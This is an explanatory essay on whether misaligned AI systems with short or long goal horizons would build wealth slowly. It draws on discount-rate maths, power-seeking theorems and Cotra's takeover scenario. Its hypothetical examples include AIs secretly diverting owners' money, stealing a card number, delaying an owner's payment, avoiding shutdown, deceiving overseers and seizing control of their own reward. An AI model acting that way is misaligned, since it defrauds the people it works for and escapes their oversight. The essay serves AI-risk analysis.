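# Time Horizons and Wealth Accumulation by Misaligned AI

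## What a time horizon is and what slow accumulation means

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Money could make such a system more dangerous because it buys computing power, labour and influence. An AI that built up a fortune over several years might use it to gain power that nobody meant it to have. Since building a fortune takes time, does this plan make sense only for an AI whose goals reach far into the future, or would an AI with a goal about the next hour gather money too?

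Suppose two AI systems each gain control of $10,000. One system's only goal is to finish a market report that a customer needs by five o'clock today. The other's goal is for as many people as possible to speak Esperanto in twenty years. The first system could buy a dataset, rent a faster computer or pay a freelancer to check its figures, but any money left after five o'clock is of no use to it. Investing the $10,000 at 5 per cent a year would earn it only $1.37 in a day. Over twenty years, the same investment would grow to about $26,500, which, ignoring inflation, would let the second system pay for many more language lessons. The second system might still spend everything at once if pupils who start now go on to teach others.

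Saying that an AI "cares about" something is shorthand for saying that it plans towards a goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines this as consistently selecting behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcome. The definition does not imply that the AI has or lacks feelings.

### Three kinds of horizon

Writers on AI use "time horizon" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

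An AI's goal horizon is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. The report-writer's ends at five o'clock, and the Esperantist's extends twenty years.

The task horizon measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the working time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the usual version, developed at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The researchers timed people on a set of tasks and then worked out the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. The result is in human working time, so it is not how long the AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of ongoing measurements that METR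 calls unreliable above 16 hours.

Another factor is how long a system expects to keep running. One copy of a chatbot may last for a single conversation, while a program that manages a warehouse may run for ten years. A system may also plan beyond its own shutdown if it expects a successor with the same goals to carry on.

An AI system's task horizon, goal horizon and expected running time can differ widely. Suppose a company has an AI agent move its customer records to new software, a job that would take an engineer twelve hours. The agent does it in forty minutes. Its goal is for the new database to pass the automatic checks, and nothing that happens afterwards affects whether it has met that goal. The company has told the agent that it will keep running for two years to do similar jobs. This agent has a task horizon of around twelve hours, a goal horizon of forty minutes and an expected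 running time of two years. A much weaker program could have a goal about the year 2046 but be unable to do a job that takes an engineer fifteen minutes.

Growing money over years requires the three to different degrees. Buying shares in an index fund takes a few minutes of work and then twenty years of waiting, so a system with a modest task horizon could manage it. But even a long measured task horizon would be weak evidence that an AI could build up a business. METR (2026) notes that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration.

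### Discount rates and discount factors

A goal can stop at a deadline, as the report-writer's does. More often, concern for the future fades gradually. Economists describe this with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which an agent's concern for an outcome falls as the outcome moves further away. A patient agent has a low discount rate. At a rate of 5 per cent, $100 that will arrive in a year is worth $100 ÷ 1.05 = $95.24 today, so the agent would choose $96 now over the $100, but would choose the $100 over $95 now.

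The discount factor expresses the same idea as a number between 0 and 1, the weight that the next period gets relative to this one. An agent with a factor near 1 is patient, while an agent with a factor of 0 considers only the current period. With a factor of 0.95, a reward ten periods away has a weight of 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so 100 points then count for as much as 60 points now. A yearly discount rate of 5 per cent corresponds to a yearly factor of 1 ÷ 1.05, or roughly 0.952.

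A discount factor means little without the length of its period, which need not be a year. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 per year is fairly patient, but with a factor of 0.95 per second, an outcome one minute away loses more than 95 per cent of its weight.

Differences in the yearly rate that hardly matter over one year become enormous over twenty:

| Discount rate | $100 in 1 year is worth today | $100 in 10 years | $100 in 20 years |
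|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99.01 | $90.53 | $81.95 |
| 5% | $95.24 | $61.39 | $37.69 |
| 50% | $66.67 | $1.73 | $0.03 |

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of ideal agents, notes that any fixed discount factor implies a time scale, which is something like a horizon. It equals 1 divided by (1 minus the factor), so a factor of 0.95 gives twenty periods. He introduces the factor as the probability that an agent survives from one cycle to the next, so a low factor can reflect a high risk of not surviving as well as a preference for earlier rewards.

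An agent that does not discount future reward may keep saving and never spend, as an example from Hutter shows. An agent earns holidays by working, and only days off count as reward. The number of days off is the square of the number of days worked in a row, so ten days of work earn 100 days off and eleven earn 121. If the agent will run for 110 days, it does best to work for ten and rest for 100. If there is no end date, working one more day is always better than stopping, since the eleventh day adds 21 days off, the twelfth adds 23, and so on. The agent therefore works for ever and its total reward is zero. By the same logic, an AI that did not discount the future and saw no end to it could reinvest its money for ever and never spend any. The claim that a patient AI would save up to gain power therefore also assumes that at some point spending becomes the better choice.

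### Episodes

Much of the discussion about where an AI's goal horizon comes from starts with how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical score (the reward), and training adjusts it slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training scores the system. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines the end of an episode as, roughly, the point beyond which training does not actively penalise a model for ignoring the results of its actions. People also use the word more loosely, for a single game of chess, for example.

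*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so an episode need not match one conversation. If an AI does a piece of work and then receives a separate reward for checking it, the checking is its own episode. Several conversations that share one reward form a single episode.

Training also uses a discount factor. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, how strongly training reinforces an action depends on the action's return, which is the reward that follows, plus the next reward times the discount factor, plus the one after that times the factor squared, and so on. With language models, developers commonly give a single reward at the end, and every action in the episode shares it. In either case, the factor describes how training assigns credit to actions. The trained system need not have the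 same factor in its own goals, or have reward as a goal at all.

A reward-seeker is an AI that aims for a high training score, usually on the current episode, so its goal horizon depends on what it counts as the episode. If developers score it after each coding exercise, the horizon may be minutes. If it treats its entire period of use as one long episode, the horizon could stretch to months, and Redwood Research argues that seizing control then becomes a much more plausible way to get a high score. A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the episode ends. The Esperantist would have such a goal under almost any training scheme.

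### Slow accumulation and quick acquisition

Slow accumulation means holding and reinvesting money over months or years so that it grows before use. Quick acquisition means earning, asking for or taking money and using it within the current task.

Quick acquisition and slow accumulation differ in how long an AI waits between getting money and using it. An agent that runs short of computing power halfway through a job, finds a company card number in a file and spends $40 on an extra hour of server time is an example of quick acquisition. Slow accumulation would be an agent that runs an online shop, moves part of each month's profit into an account its owner does not know about and leaves it invested for three years. The distinction does not depend on whether the AI got the money honestly. An AI that does an hour of freelance translation and spends the fee on a better dictionary has acquired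 money quickly and fairly, while one that steals a large sum in one night and holds it for six years is accumulating slowly.

Slow accumulation can also be what the owner asked for. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith lists helping a company grow over the next five years and looking after a retirement portfolio among the tasks that would need an AI to look fairly far ahead. An AI on such a job reinvests money for years as part of the task, so when tasks are long enough, it becomes hard to tell doing the job from accumulating wealth. The difference is clear when the money remains after the job that earned it has ended.

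Much of the disagreement about whether short-horizon AIs would seek money comes from people having different ways of getting it in mind. Carlsmith's condition is that an AI's concern for consequences must reach far enough ahead for it to get the power in question and then use it. He notes that with ten minutes left on a coding task, breaking into extra computers might help in principle but take too long. Similarly, an AI whose goal ends in an hour has plenty of time to use a card number it finds in a file, but not to build wealth in an index fund, which takes years. So if one person says that an AI with a short goal horizon would obviously go after money and another says that it obviously would not, they may both be right, because the first is thinking of the card and the second of the fund.

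Slow accumulation also has practical requirements that quick acquisition mostly avoids. The AI must keep the money in an account or company that outlasts the current run. The same system, a successor or a person acting on its instructions must be around to spend the money at the end. Throughout that time, the owner, a bank or an auditor may notice the accumulation.

### Why money serves almost any goal

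The report-writer and the Esperantist have different goals, but both can use $10,000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues list earning money as an example, because it can buy tools and resources, along with persuading others and keeping one's goals intact. Money is a particularly clear case because, unlike a chemistry laboratory, it isn't tied to one use. Its holder can decide later whether to spend $10,000 on a laboratory, a lawyer, a month of server time or a bribe. A 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues formalizes the idea. They define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of possible goals, and prove that, in a large class of environments, the best course of action for a randomly drawn goal tends to lead towards high-power situations.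 Training does not draw goals at random, so the theorem does not show how likely any actual AI is to behave this way.

Cash is also useful only until the goal it serves is reached. Ngo and colleagues make this point about survival. They take up Stuart Russell's line that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, and add that survival would then be useful only for as long as fetching the coffee takes. Something can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting, and Carlsmith thinks people often overlook this. His example is an employee with even odds of successfully stealing $10 million from her company, who would have to leave her normal life and go on the run if she succeeded. She would have plenty of uses for the money, but she may still do better to keep her job.

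There are three views on when slow accumulation would be worthwhile for a misaligned AI. The first is that it depends on patience, so only a system with a goal reaching years ahead would hold and reinvest money. The second is that systems with short horizons would also gather money, because it helps with near goals as well as distant ones. The third is that it depends mainly on removal risk, the yearly chance that somebody shuts down, retrains or replaces the AI, or that it loses what it holds. On this view, the AI would accumulate slowly if that risk is low and rush to use the money if it is high.

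## The case that slow accumulation needs a patient goal

The argument that only a patient AI would save starts from Carlsmith's condition that an AI must care about outcomes far enough ahead to get power and then use it. He expects many of the most dangerous attempts to gain power, which aim at large amounts of resources, to require a fair amount of patience.

Suppose an AI's goal is for a country to ban fishing in its waters. It could spend six years building up a fund and two years paying for a campaign, then wait a year for the ban to take effect. If the AI cares only about the next seven years, the ban will come too late to matter to it, and it would do better to start a small campaign today. The longer plan makes sense only if the AI's goal horizon is longer than nine years.

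Carlsmith's condition is met if even one part of an AI's motivation is patient. He gives the example of an AI that comes to understand harmlessness as minimising harm even in the distant future, though its developers never intended that. Such an AI might care mostly about finishing today's work and still have some reason to save. To judge whether that reason is strong enough, Carlsmith compares the AI's best way of seeking power with its best alternative, counting how much it values the power, how much it objects to the steps along the way and how bad a failed attempt would be. Hidden saving compares poorly for an impatient AI, because the lies and secret transfers start right away and the risk of discovery lasts throughout, but the benefit comes only at the end.

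Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk skip most of this comparison because they imagine a superintelligent system that could take over the world easily and by many routes. Such a system would hardly need to accumulate wealth slowly. Slow accumulation is a plan for a weaker AI that can't just take what it wants, so the delay and other drawbacks matter a great deal to it.

### Growth against discounting

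The argument can be put as a short calculation. An AI has wealth W, which grows at a rate r per year. The AI has a discount rate of d per year and spends the money after T years. By then the money has grown to W × e^(rT), where e is about 2.718, and the AI gives an outcome T years away a weight of e^(−dT). Multiplying the two gives the value of the plan today:

W × e^((r − d)T)

If the growth rate r is larger than the discount rate d, the present value of the money rises with the waiting time T, and the AI should hold it. If r is smaller than d, each year of waiting loses value, and the AI should spend now. Any yearly risk of removal adds to the discount rate, so r has to exceed the sum of the two for waiting to be worthwhile.

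The rates in this formula compound continuously, so they have a slightly larger effect than the same rates compounded once a year. Growth of 30 per cent multiplies money by 1.35 in a year, and a discount rate of 50 per cent gives next year's outcomes a weight of 0.61.

At r = 30 per cent, which is far more than an ordinary investor can expect to earn year after year, $10,000 becomes $10,253 in one month, a gain of 2.5 per cent. An AI with a goal about the next month has almost nothing to gain from investing, and a small fee or a slight risk of discovery would wipe out the gain. In ten years, the $10,000 grows to about $200,000. An AI with a ten-year goal therefore has a strong reason to wait, unless its discount rate is close to or above 30 per cent.

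If an AI has a goal about the next hour, and its concern fades over about that long (1/d is one hour), its discount rate is nearly 900,000 per cent a year. Money would have to almost triple every hour to be worth holding.

The calculation so far treats every dollar as equally useful, but gaining power often requires large purchases that can't be made in parts. Suppose the AI has $1 million and wants to buy a data centre that costs $1 billion. It needs a thousandfold increase, which takes ln(1,000) ÷ 0.3 = 23 years at a 30 per cent return. A data centre in 23 years is worth 32 per cent as much to the AI as one today if the AI's discount rate is 5 per cent, and 0.001 per cent as much if the rate is 50 per cent.

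The percentage that remains is (starting sum ÷ target)^(d/r), so it depends on the ratio of the discount rate d to the growth rate r. The table shows how much it changes with the growth rate.

| Growth rate | Time from $1 million to $1 billion | Value left at d = 5% | Value left at d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 69 years | 3% | almost 0% |
| 30% a year | 23 years | 32% | 0.001% |
| 100% a year | 7 years | 71% | 3% |
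| doubling every week | 10 weeks | 99% | 91% |

The AI then has to compare the discounted value of the data centre with what it could do with $1 million today. Suppose spending the million now would achieve 0.1 per cent as much as the data centre. An AI with a 5 per cent discount rate should still wait, because the data centre retains 32 per cent of its value after discounting. An AI with a 50 per cent discount rate should spend the million now, because the data centre retains only 0.001 per cent.

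There is a gap in this argument. If $1 million were no use to the AI today, even the impatient AI would do better to wait, because a payoff discounted to 0.001 per cent of its value is still worth more than nothing. But it would gain so little by waiting that almost any drawback would dissuade it, and losing a few minutes of work on its current task might be enough. An AI whose goal ends at a deadline has no reason at all to wait for a payoff that comes later, because it gives zero weight to anything after the deadline.

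The last row of the table is the main exception to the view that saving takes patience. Money that doubles every week grows by a factor of about 20 in a month, as much as it would in ten years at 30 per cent a year. An AI with a one-month goal would then have as much reason to hold its money as an AI with a ten-year goal has at ordinary rates. The incentive to save depends on how many times the money can double within the AI's horizon. At 30 per cent a year, one doubling takes about 2.3 years, so a one-month horizon contains 0.04 of a doubling and a twenty-year horizon contains nearly nine.

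Weekly doubling couldn't last long. It would turn $1 million into $1 trillion in 20 weeks, and few opportunities that turn $1,000 into $2,000 in a week would do the same for $1 billion. So the exception matters most for small sums over short periods, as when an AI resells concert tickets for a month. It would matter more if AI made the whole economy grow much faster, since money could then double several times within a horizon that now looks short. The strongest version of the patience view is therefore that an AI's horizon must be long compared with the time its money takes to double, which means years at any rate of return investors are used to.

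### When to stop waiting

Nothing in the simple formula makes an AI stop saving and spend. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), a synthesis of work on waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, treats every decision to wait as a growing reward multiplied by a falling weight. The best rule is to wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and to act when the two become equal. If both rates are constant and different, the agent either waits forever or doesn't wait at all. Hutter's agent, which keeps working and never takes its holiday, has the same problem.

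But growth usually slows, and the AI then has a best time to spend. Suppose it earns 30 per cent at first but uses up its best opportunities, so that its growth rate falls by about a tenth each year. Tannira and Bettencourt give a formula for this case. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, the AI should wait 18 years, by which time its money has multiplied by 12. At 25 per cent, it should wait just under two years and end up with 1.6 times its starting money. At 30 per cent or more, it should spend immediately.

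The result is different if the money comes from income instead of investment. Suppose an AI diverts $1,000 a month from its owner and keeps it as cash. It can spend only once, because spending will expose it. Its hoard doubles in the second month, from $1,000 to $2,000, but its percentage growth slows after that. By Tannira and Bettencourt's rule, the best time to spend is after 1/d years, where d is the AI's discount rate. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that is 20 years and $240,000. At 50 per cent, it is two years and $24,000. So an AI that is impatient by most standards would still hoard money for two years, but it would end up with a tenth as much as the more patient one.

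If the AI doesn't have to spend everything at once, it may want to spread its spending out, because the first $1,000 usually achieves more than the hundredth. Tannira and Bettencourt work through a standard case in which each doubling of spending adds the same amount of value. The agent then spends a fixed share of its wealth each period, and the share depends only on its discount rate. With money growing at 30 per cent, an AI with a discount rate of 5 per cent would spend about 5 per cent of its wealth each year, and its fortune would multiply by 12 in ten years. A less patient AI, with a discount rate of 50 per cent, would also hold money, but it would spend 39 per cent each year and have only 14 per cent of its starting wealth after ten years. For the fortune to grow, the growth rate r must again be greater than the discount rate d.

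Risk makes waiting less attractive. For an agent that dislikes uncertainty, Tannira and Bettencourt subtract a penalty from the growth rate, equal to half the agent's risk aversion times the square of the volatility (how much returns swing from year to year). With a risk aversion of 2 and a volatility of 40 per cent, the penalty is 16 percentage points. An investment that grows at 30 per cent on average is then no better than a guaranteed 14 per cent, so an AI with a discount rate of 20 per cent would spend its money.

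Tannira and Bettencourt also point out that slower growth and a higher discount rate have the same effect on behaviour. An AI that spends its money straight away may have an impatient goal, or it may not know of a good investment. Someone who saw only the spending could not tell which, and the AI might start saving as soon as it found a good investment.

All of these cases assume a particular pattern of growth. *Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici, 2013) proves a more general result about two agents with the same project, which brings an uncertain stream of gains and losses. Each agent can stop at any time and collect a final payment. One agent is more patient than the other if it gives relatively more weight to later times than to earlier ones. The more patient agent never stops before the less patient one, whatever the pattern of gains and losses, and the project is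 worth at least as much to it.

If a project has costs now and gains later, a patient agent may accept the costs while an impatient agent gives up. If the gains come first, both agents can take them and leave. An impatient agent never has a reason to stay when a patient agent does not. An AI that pays to keep a hidden account open for years faces costs now and gains later.

The result requires that the agent be free to stop whenever it likes. If it had to choose between quitting at once and staying to the end, a patient agent might quit where an impatient one would stay, because it gives more weight to a loss in the final year. The final payment must also not be negative. When it is negative, a patient agent may deal with a chore that gets worse over time, or stop polluting, sooner than an impatient agent would.

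The condition most likely to fail for an AI is that the agent can decide only when to stop, since an AI with money can usually also make it grow faster. Quah and Strulovici give an example in which this leads the more patient agent to stop earlier. The agent has to get through a stretch of work that pays little before it reaches one that pays very well. It can go through the first stretch slowly and earn a little, or twice as fast at a small cost. Every agent stops after the well-paid stretch, because carrying on would be ruinous. A patient agent hurries through the first stretch and so finishes sooner. Likewise, a patient AI might pay to expand its business quickly, reach its target in eight years and spend the money, while a less patient AI that avoided the cost would still be saving in year ten.

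Quah and Strulovici recover the original result for cases in which there is no final payment and having more, such as a larger firm or more capital, always gives a higher payoff at each moment. The more patient agent then has at least as much capital at every moment and stops no earlier. This version fits the question about AI well because it covers how much the AI owns as well as how long it waits. However, the theorem only ranks a patient AI above an impatient one. The difference could be a day or a decade, and estimating it takes calculations like the one with the data centre.

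### Power as a range of options

The theorems on waiting assume an agent that already has a use for the money. The theorem about power suggests that most goals would give it such a use. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; presented at a conference in 2021) uses a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model in which actions move an agent from one state to another. A goal assigns a reward to every state, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward, with later rewards discounted.

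To measure the power of a state, Turner and colleagues take a goal at random and work out the most discounted reward that an agent starting in that state could get. They subtract the reward for the starting state, since the agent can't change where it is now. Next, they scale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Finally, they average over many goals:

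Power of s = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over goals of (best total reward from s − reward in s)

A state's power depends on how patient the agent is, because the formula includes γ. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in either for ever, the power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

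Now suppose the agent can stay where it is or step into a neighbouring state, but must come straight back from the neighbour. The power of its position is then 2/3 for an agent that looks only one step ahead, 0.61 for an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, and 0.58 for an agent that hardly discounts. Having to come back doesn't reduce the power of the agent that looks one step ahead, because the return happens after that step.

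The same formula can show why patience matters for wealth. Suppose an agent can spend its money now and choose one of two rooms to stay in forever. Or it can save, in which case it must pass through three corridors, one step each, before choosing one of ten rooms. Spending now gives it a power of 0.67 whatever its discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.5, saving gives it a power of only 0.55, because it puts so little weight on anything beyond the corridors. With a factor of 0.95, saving gives it a power of 0.85. So in this example, an agent has more power with money saved than with money spent only if its discount factor is above about 0.74.

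Turner and colleagues' theorems are harder to reconcile with the view that accumulation depends on patience. One theorem covers a choice between two actions, where the futures available after one include a copy of all the futures available after the other. They prove that the action with more options is best for most goals. "Most" here means that if we shuffle any goal's rewards among the states in every possible way, keeping more options open is best for at least as many of the resulting goals as giving them up is. The theorem holds at every discount factor from 0 to 1, so an impatient agent would also tend to keep its options open.

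This is a real problem for the patience view if that view holds that short-sighted agents have no interest in power, but it is much less of a problem for the narrower claim about slow accumulation. The theorem requires a copy of the futures with the same timing, so the additional options must involve no extra delay. An agent that saves has to wait for its additional options, so the theorem does not apply to it. Turner and colleagues describe the necessary symmetries as hard to satisfy. At a discount factor of exactly 0, the agent may also be indifferent between more options and fewer. For example, an agent that looks one step ahead and can see only the doors has no reason to prefer a door with many rooms behind it to a door with one.

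The results that apply to a wider range of environments are about extremely patient agents. An agent with a discount factor of 1 cares only about its average reward in the long run, not how long it takes to get somewhere. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of final states. Since shutdown is often a single final state, these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent with a randomly shuffled goal would usually avoid the ghosts, because "game over" is only one outcome and staying alive leaves thousands. Turner and colleagues also show that power changes smoothly near a discount factor of 1, so an action that leads to more power at 1 also does so slightly below it. They leave for future work whether most goals would make that action the best one at those lower factors.

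Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents accumulate resources when the discount factor is near 1, which is also where the patience view expects slow accumulation. Even at a factor of 1, seeking power isn't always the best choice. They describe an environment in which going north leads to a power of 0.75 and going north-east leads to 0.67, yet north is the best direction for only a third of randomly chosen goals. North leads to more power because power is an average across goals, and north is very good for a few goals but a detour for the rest. A patient AI could likewise have a goal that a large fortune would do little to help, such as keeping one small garden alive for fifty years.

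### From avoiding shutdown to gathering money

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the step from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and, most strongly, that they would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity. He accepts that money is useful for many of his own goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

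Turner and colleagues' proofs are mostly about an agent keeping its options open by staying switched on. Thorstad points out that an AI could avoid shutdown without taking over anything, and he considers two arguments that might connect avoiding shutdown to taking over. The first is that an AI needs resources to protect its options. But even if AIs value their options, they may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe, and an AI with no humans to deal with could have fewer options. The second is that an AI seeks power by definition, since it moves to states with more power. But power in Turner and colleagues' sense only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, so an AI that puts itself in a good position to save the whales is also seeking power.

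Thorstad also doubts that counting options shows much about what an AI would do. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent does things like count sheep, moving around freely but never leaving. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that agents with most goals would enter it. Developers could then remove the danger just by telling AIs about Dreamland. If a clever AI would instead stay out because the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is not what matters, and the fact that shutdown is a single state does not show that an AI would avoid it.

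His last objection is that a goal isn't likely just because shuffling another goal's values would produce it. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would produce a person who preferred robbery, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been that person. Likewise, an AI's training may make some goals far more likely than others, no matter how many shuffled versions of its goal would favour resisting shutdown.

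Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this, calling the link to resources a conjecture and saying that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Thorstad seems right that the theorems do not extend to gathering resources.

The case for patience does not depend on the theorems, though. The growth calculation shows that saving serves a particular goal, such as the Esperantist's, if money helps achieve it and the growth rate is higher than the discount rate. This argument applies only to an AI that has a far-reaching goal, can hold money and has no other aim that outweighs saving, so it does not support a claim about most AIs.

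Thorstad's bank robbery example is also a better argument against theft than against saving. Many people who would never rob a bank put money into a pension for thirty years, because saving wages breaks none of the rules they care about. An AI with a patient goal and a strong dislike of harming people could do the same if its owner let it keep some of its earnings. Thorstad's strongest claim depends on a separate question, which is whether those savings would ever be large enough to threaten anyone.

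## The case that short-horizon systems would gather money too

The growth calculation shows why an impatient AI would not invest, but there are other ways to get money, and money is useful for most goals long before it has had time to grow. An AI with a short goal horizon might gather money because it helps with its current task, because the task lasts for years, because the AI wants control over its own score, or because many short-lived copies work together. Some of these motives lead to quick acquisition and others to slow accumulation.

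### Money that helps within the task

An AI agent has two days to forecast a town's demand for electricity, and it doesn't care about anything that happens after the deadline. The forecast needs twelve hours on rented computers, which cost $800, and the agent has no money. It could earn $500 a day by translating documents, but earning $800 would take 1.6 days and leave only 9.6 hours, too few to run the forecast. Asking the town for the money would take ten minutes, and so would using a card number that an official left in a shared file.

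| Way of getting $800 | Time it takes | Time left for the 12-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the town | 10 minutes | almost 48 hours |
| Use the card in the file | 10 minutes | almost 48 hours |
| Earn it at $500 a day | 1.6 days | 9.6 hours |
| Invest a gift of $500 at 30 per cent a year | more than a year and a half | none |

If the agent had twenty days, earning the money would take 8 per cent of its time instead of 80 per cent, and the card would save it very little time. A short horizon therefore discourages earning and investing, but not getting money in other ways. Whether the agent asks or takes depends on how likely the town is to agree and whether the agent objects to theft.

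This is quick acquisition, and the argument for it is hard to dispute. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that resources help an agent achieve its goals, and this is as true of a goal due on Friday as of one due in 2050. But once the forecast is finished, the agent has no use for any money left over. More generally, Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that short-horizon agents are more likely than long-horizon agents to give up a kind of power when they have finished with it.

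A short task can still absorb a lot of money. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives the example of a system that has to solve a maths problem correctly and uses huge amounts of computing to check its answer repeatedly. Turner and colleagues cite an extreme version from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If an answer has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and each $10 check halves that chance, ten checks bring it down to about 0.001 per cent. An eleventh lowers it by only another 0.0005 percentage points. An agent that cared only about being correct would still buy the eleventh check, but the slightest worry that its owner might object to the bill would stop it.

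Short horizons also weaken the usual deterrents. The town will find the $800 on next month's card statement. That would matter to an agent with a twenty-year goal, but not to one whose goal ends in two days. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) models a similar effect. Its agent has a budget that rises and falls with its results, and must stop when the budget reaches zero. The agent can never lose more than it has, so the person who deployed it bears any further loss.

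In one example, a chatbot tracks a user's satisfaction score and takes into account that the user will leave if it falls to zero. A fairly detailed answer has a 90 per cent chance of adding 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20, for an average gain of 7. An extremely detailed answer has a 95 per cent chance of adding 10 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 4.5. The fairly detailed answer is better for the user. But if the score is 10 and only one answer remains, the chatbot can't lose more than 10 points. Its average gains become 8 for the fairly detailed answer and 9 for the extremely detailed one, so it gives the latter. With many answers still to come, losing the user would also mean losing all later points, which gives the chatbot a reason for caution.

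The same reasoning could lead an AI to gamble. An agent that has $400 and needs $800 by tomorrow could bet it all on red at roulette, which gives it a 49 per cent chance of reaching $800. An agent with ten years would do better to save, since the bet loses 2.7 per cent on average.

Shortening an AI's horizon, then, does not make it safer in every respect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of a system that recommends articles. Clickbait gets a better response at first, but users then lose trust in the recommendations and the system does worse. A system with a short horizon takes into account the early gain but not the later loss. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to manipulate the people who provide the reward.

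### Long assigned tasks

Suppose an owner asks an AI to run an online shop for a year and will judge it by the shop's bank balance on 31 December. The shop starts with $20,000 and makes a profit of 4 per cent a month on the money in the business. If the AI pays the profits to the owner each month, the balance stays at $20,000. If it reinvests them, the balance reaches about $32,000. The AI therefore accumulates money for a year, even though it doesn't care what happens after 31 December.

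This slow accumulation could bring the AI into conflict with its owner. If the owner asks for $5,000 in November to mend a roof, paying would reduce the year-end balance, so the AI has a reason to delay until the new year. In the last week of December, it might also stop ordering stock, because it would pay for the stock before the deadline and sell it afterward.

This case is consistent with the patience view, since the AI is patient until 31 December. But it removes much of the reassurance people might take from that view, because the AI's patience came with the job its owner gave it, not from a strange ambition about the distant future. Carlsmith expects demand for AIs that plan over long periods.

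Slow accumulation may not require a horizon as long as the task. Suppose the owner scores the AI every midnight on its current balance, and the AI cares only about the next score. Paying out profits would lower that night's balance, so the AI keeps them in the business. It does the same every day, and by the end of the year it has the same $32,000 as an AI that planned for December from the start.

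*MONA* (2025), a paper on training systems to optimise only a short way ahead, describes the general pattern. Such a system can still carry out a long scheme if the early steps happen to score well on their own, because it then reaches the later stages by accident, when the payoff is within its horizon. But the shop's AI would never spend $3,000 on a packing machine that takes six months to pay for itself, because tonight's balance would fall. Nor would it move money to a secret account that the owner's score leaves out. So a one-day horizon leads to slow accumulation only if saving scores well every day, which secret saving usually won't.

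A short task can also have long-lasting results. An AI might spend an hour setting up a pension plan that then grows for thirty years, but the money belongs to the customer and the AI has no further interest in it.

The most worrying assignment would be a long one with no clear end. An AI told to keep a company growing has no deadline after which money becomes useless to it. Like Hutter's agent that never takes its holiday, it may never reach a point where paying out is better than reinvesting.

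### Control over the score

Some people expect a reward-seeker, an AI that aims for a high training score, to want far more than a high score on its current task. In *Without specific countermeasures*, a 2022 essay on how AI might take over, Ajeya Cotra describes a hypothetical company that trains a highly capable model called Alex using human feedback on many kinds of tasks, then runs hundreds of thousands of copies of it to do scientific research. Cotra assumes the company races ahead with only basic safety measures, and she says the story is deliberately simplified.

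While people are firmly in control, Alex gets the highest scores by appearing helpful and safe, and by deceiving people only when it can get away with it. After its release, copies of Alex work much faster than people can follow. The money they earn for the company buys more computers, which run more copies. The staff who score Alex come to rely on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising.

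Cotra argues that Alex could not get the maximum score every time under these conditions, because training works only if Alex can earn higher scores by doing better, and because people make mistakes. If Alex controlled the scoring, it could give itself the maximum every time. An attempt to seize control would probably fail at first. But if Alex expects to average 70 per cent of the maximum under human control, and a failed attempt would score zero, the attempt becomes worthwhile once its chance of success passes 70 per cent.

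She then considers what Alex might understand by "reward". If it wants a high number in the company's records, it could take over the data centre that holds them. If it wants particular people to enter a high number, it could take those people hostage. If it wants people to believe that it is doing well, it could control everything they see. In each case, Alex would have to stay in control afterwards, because people would try to regain control and record a very low score.

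Whether this leads to slow accumulation depends on how far into the future Alex cares about its score. Carlsmith thinks people are sometimes too quick to assume that an AI that wants a high reward on the current episode also wants high rewards for all time, and that Cotra's essay isn't clear enough about the difference. In his example, no takeover will be possible for at least six months, so a reward-seeker whose episode is shorter than that has no reason to prepare for one. It might report other AIs that are preparing, if that would raise its score.

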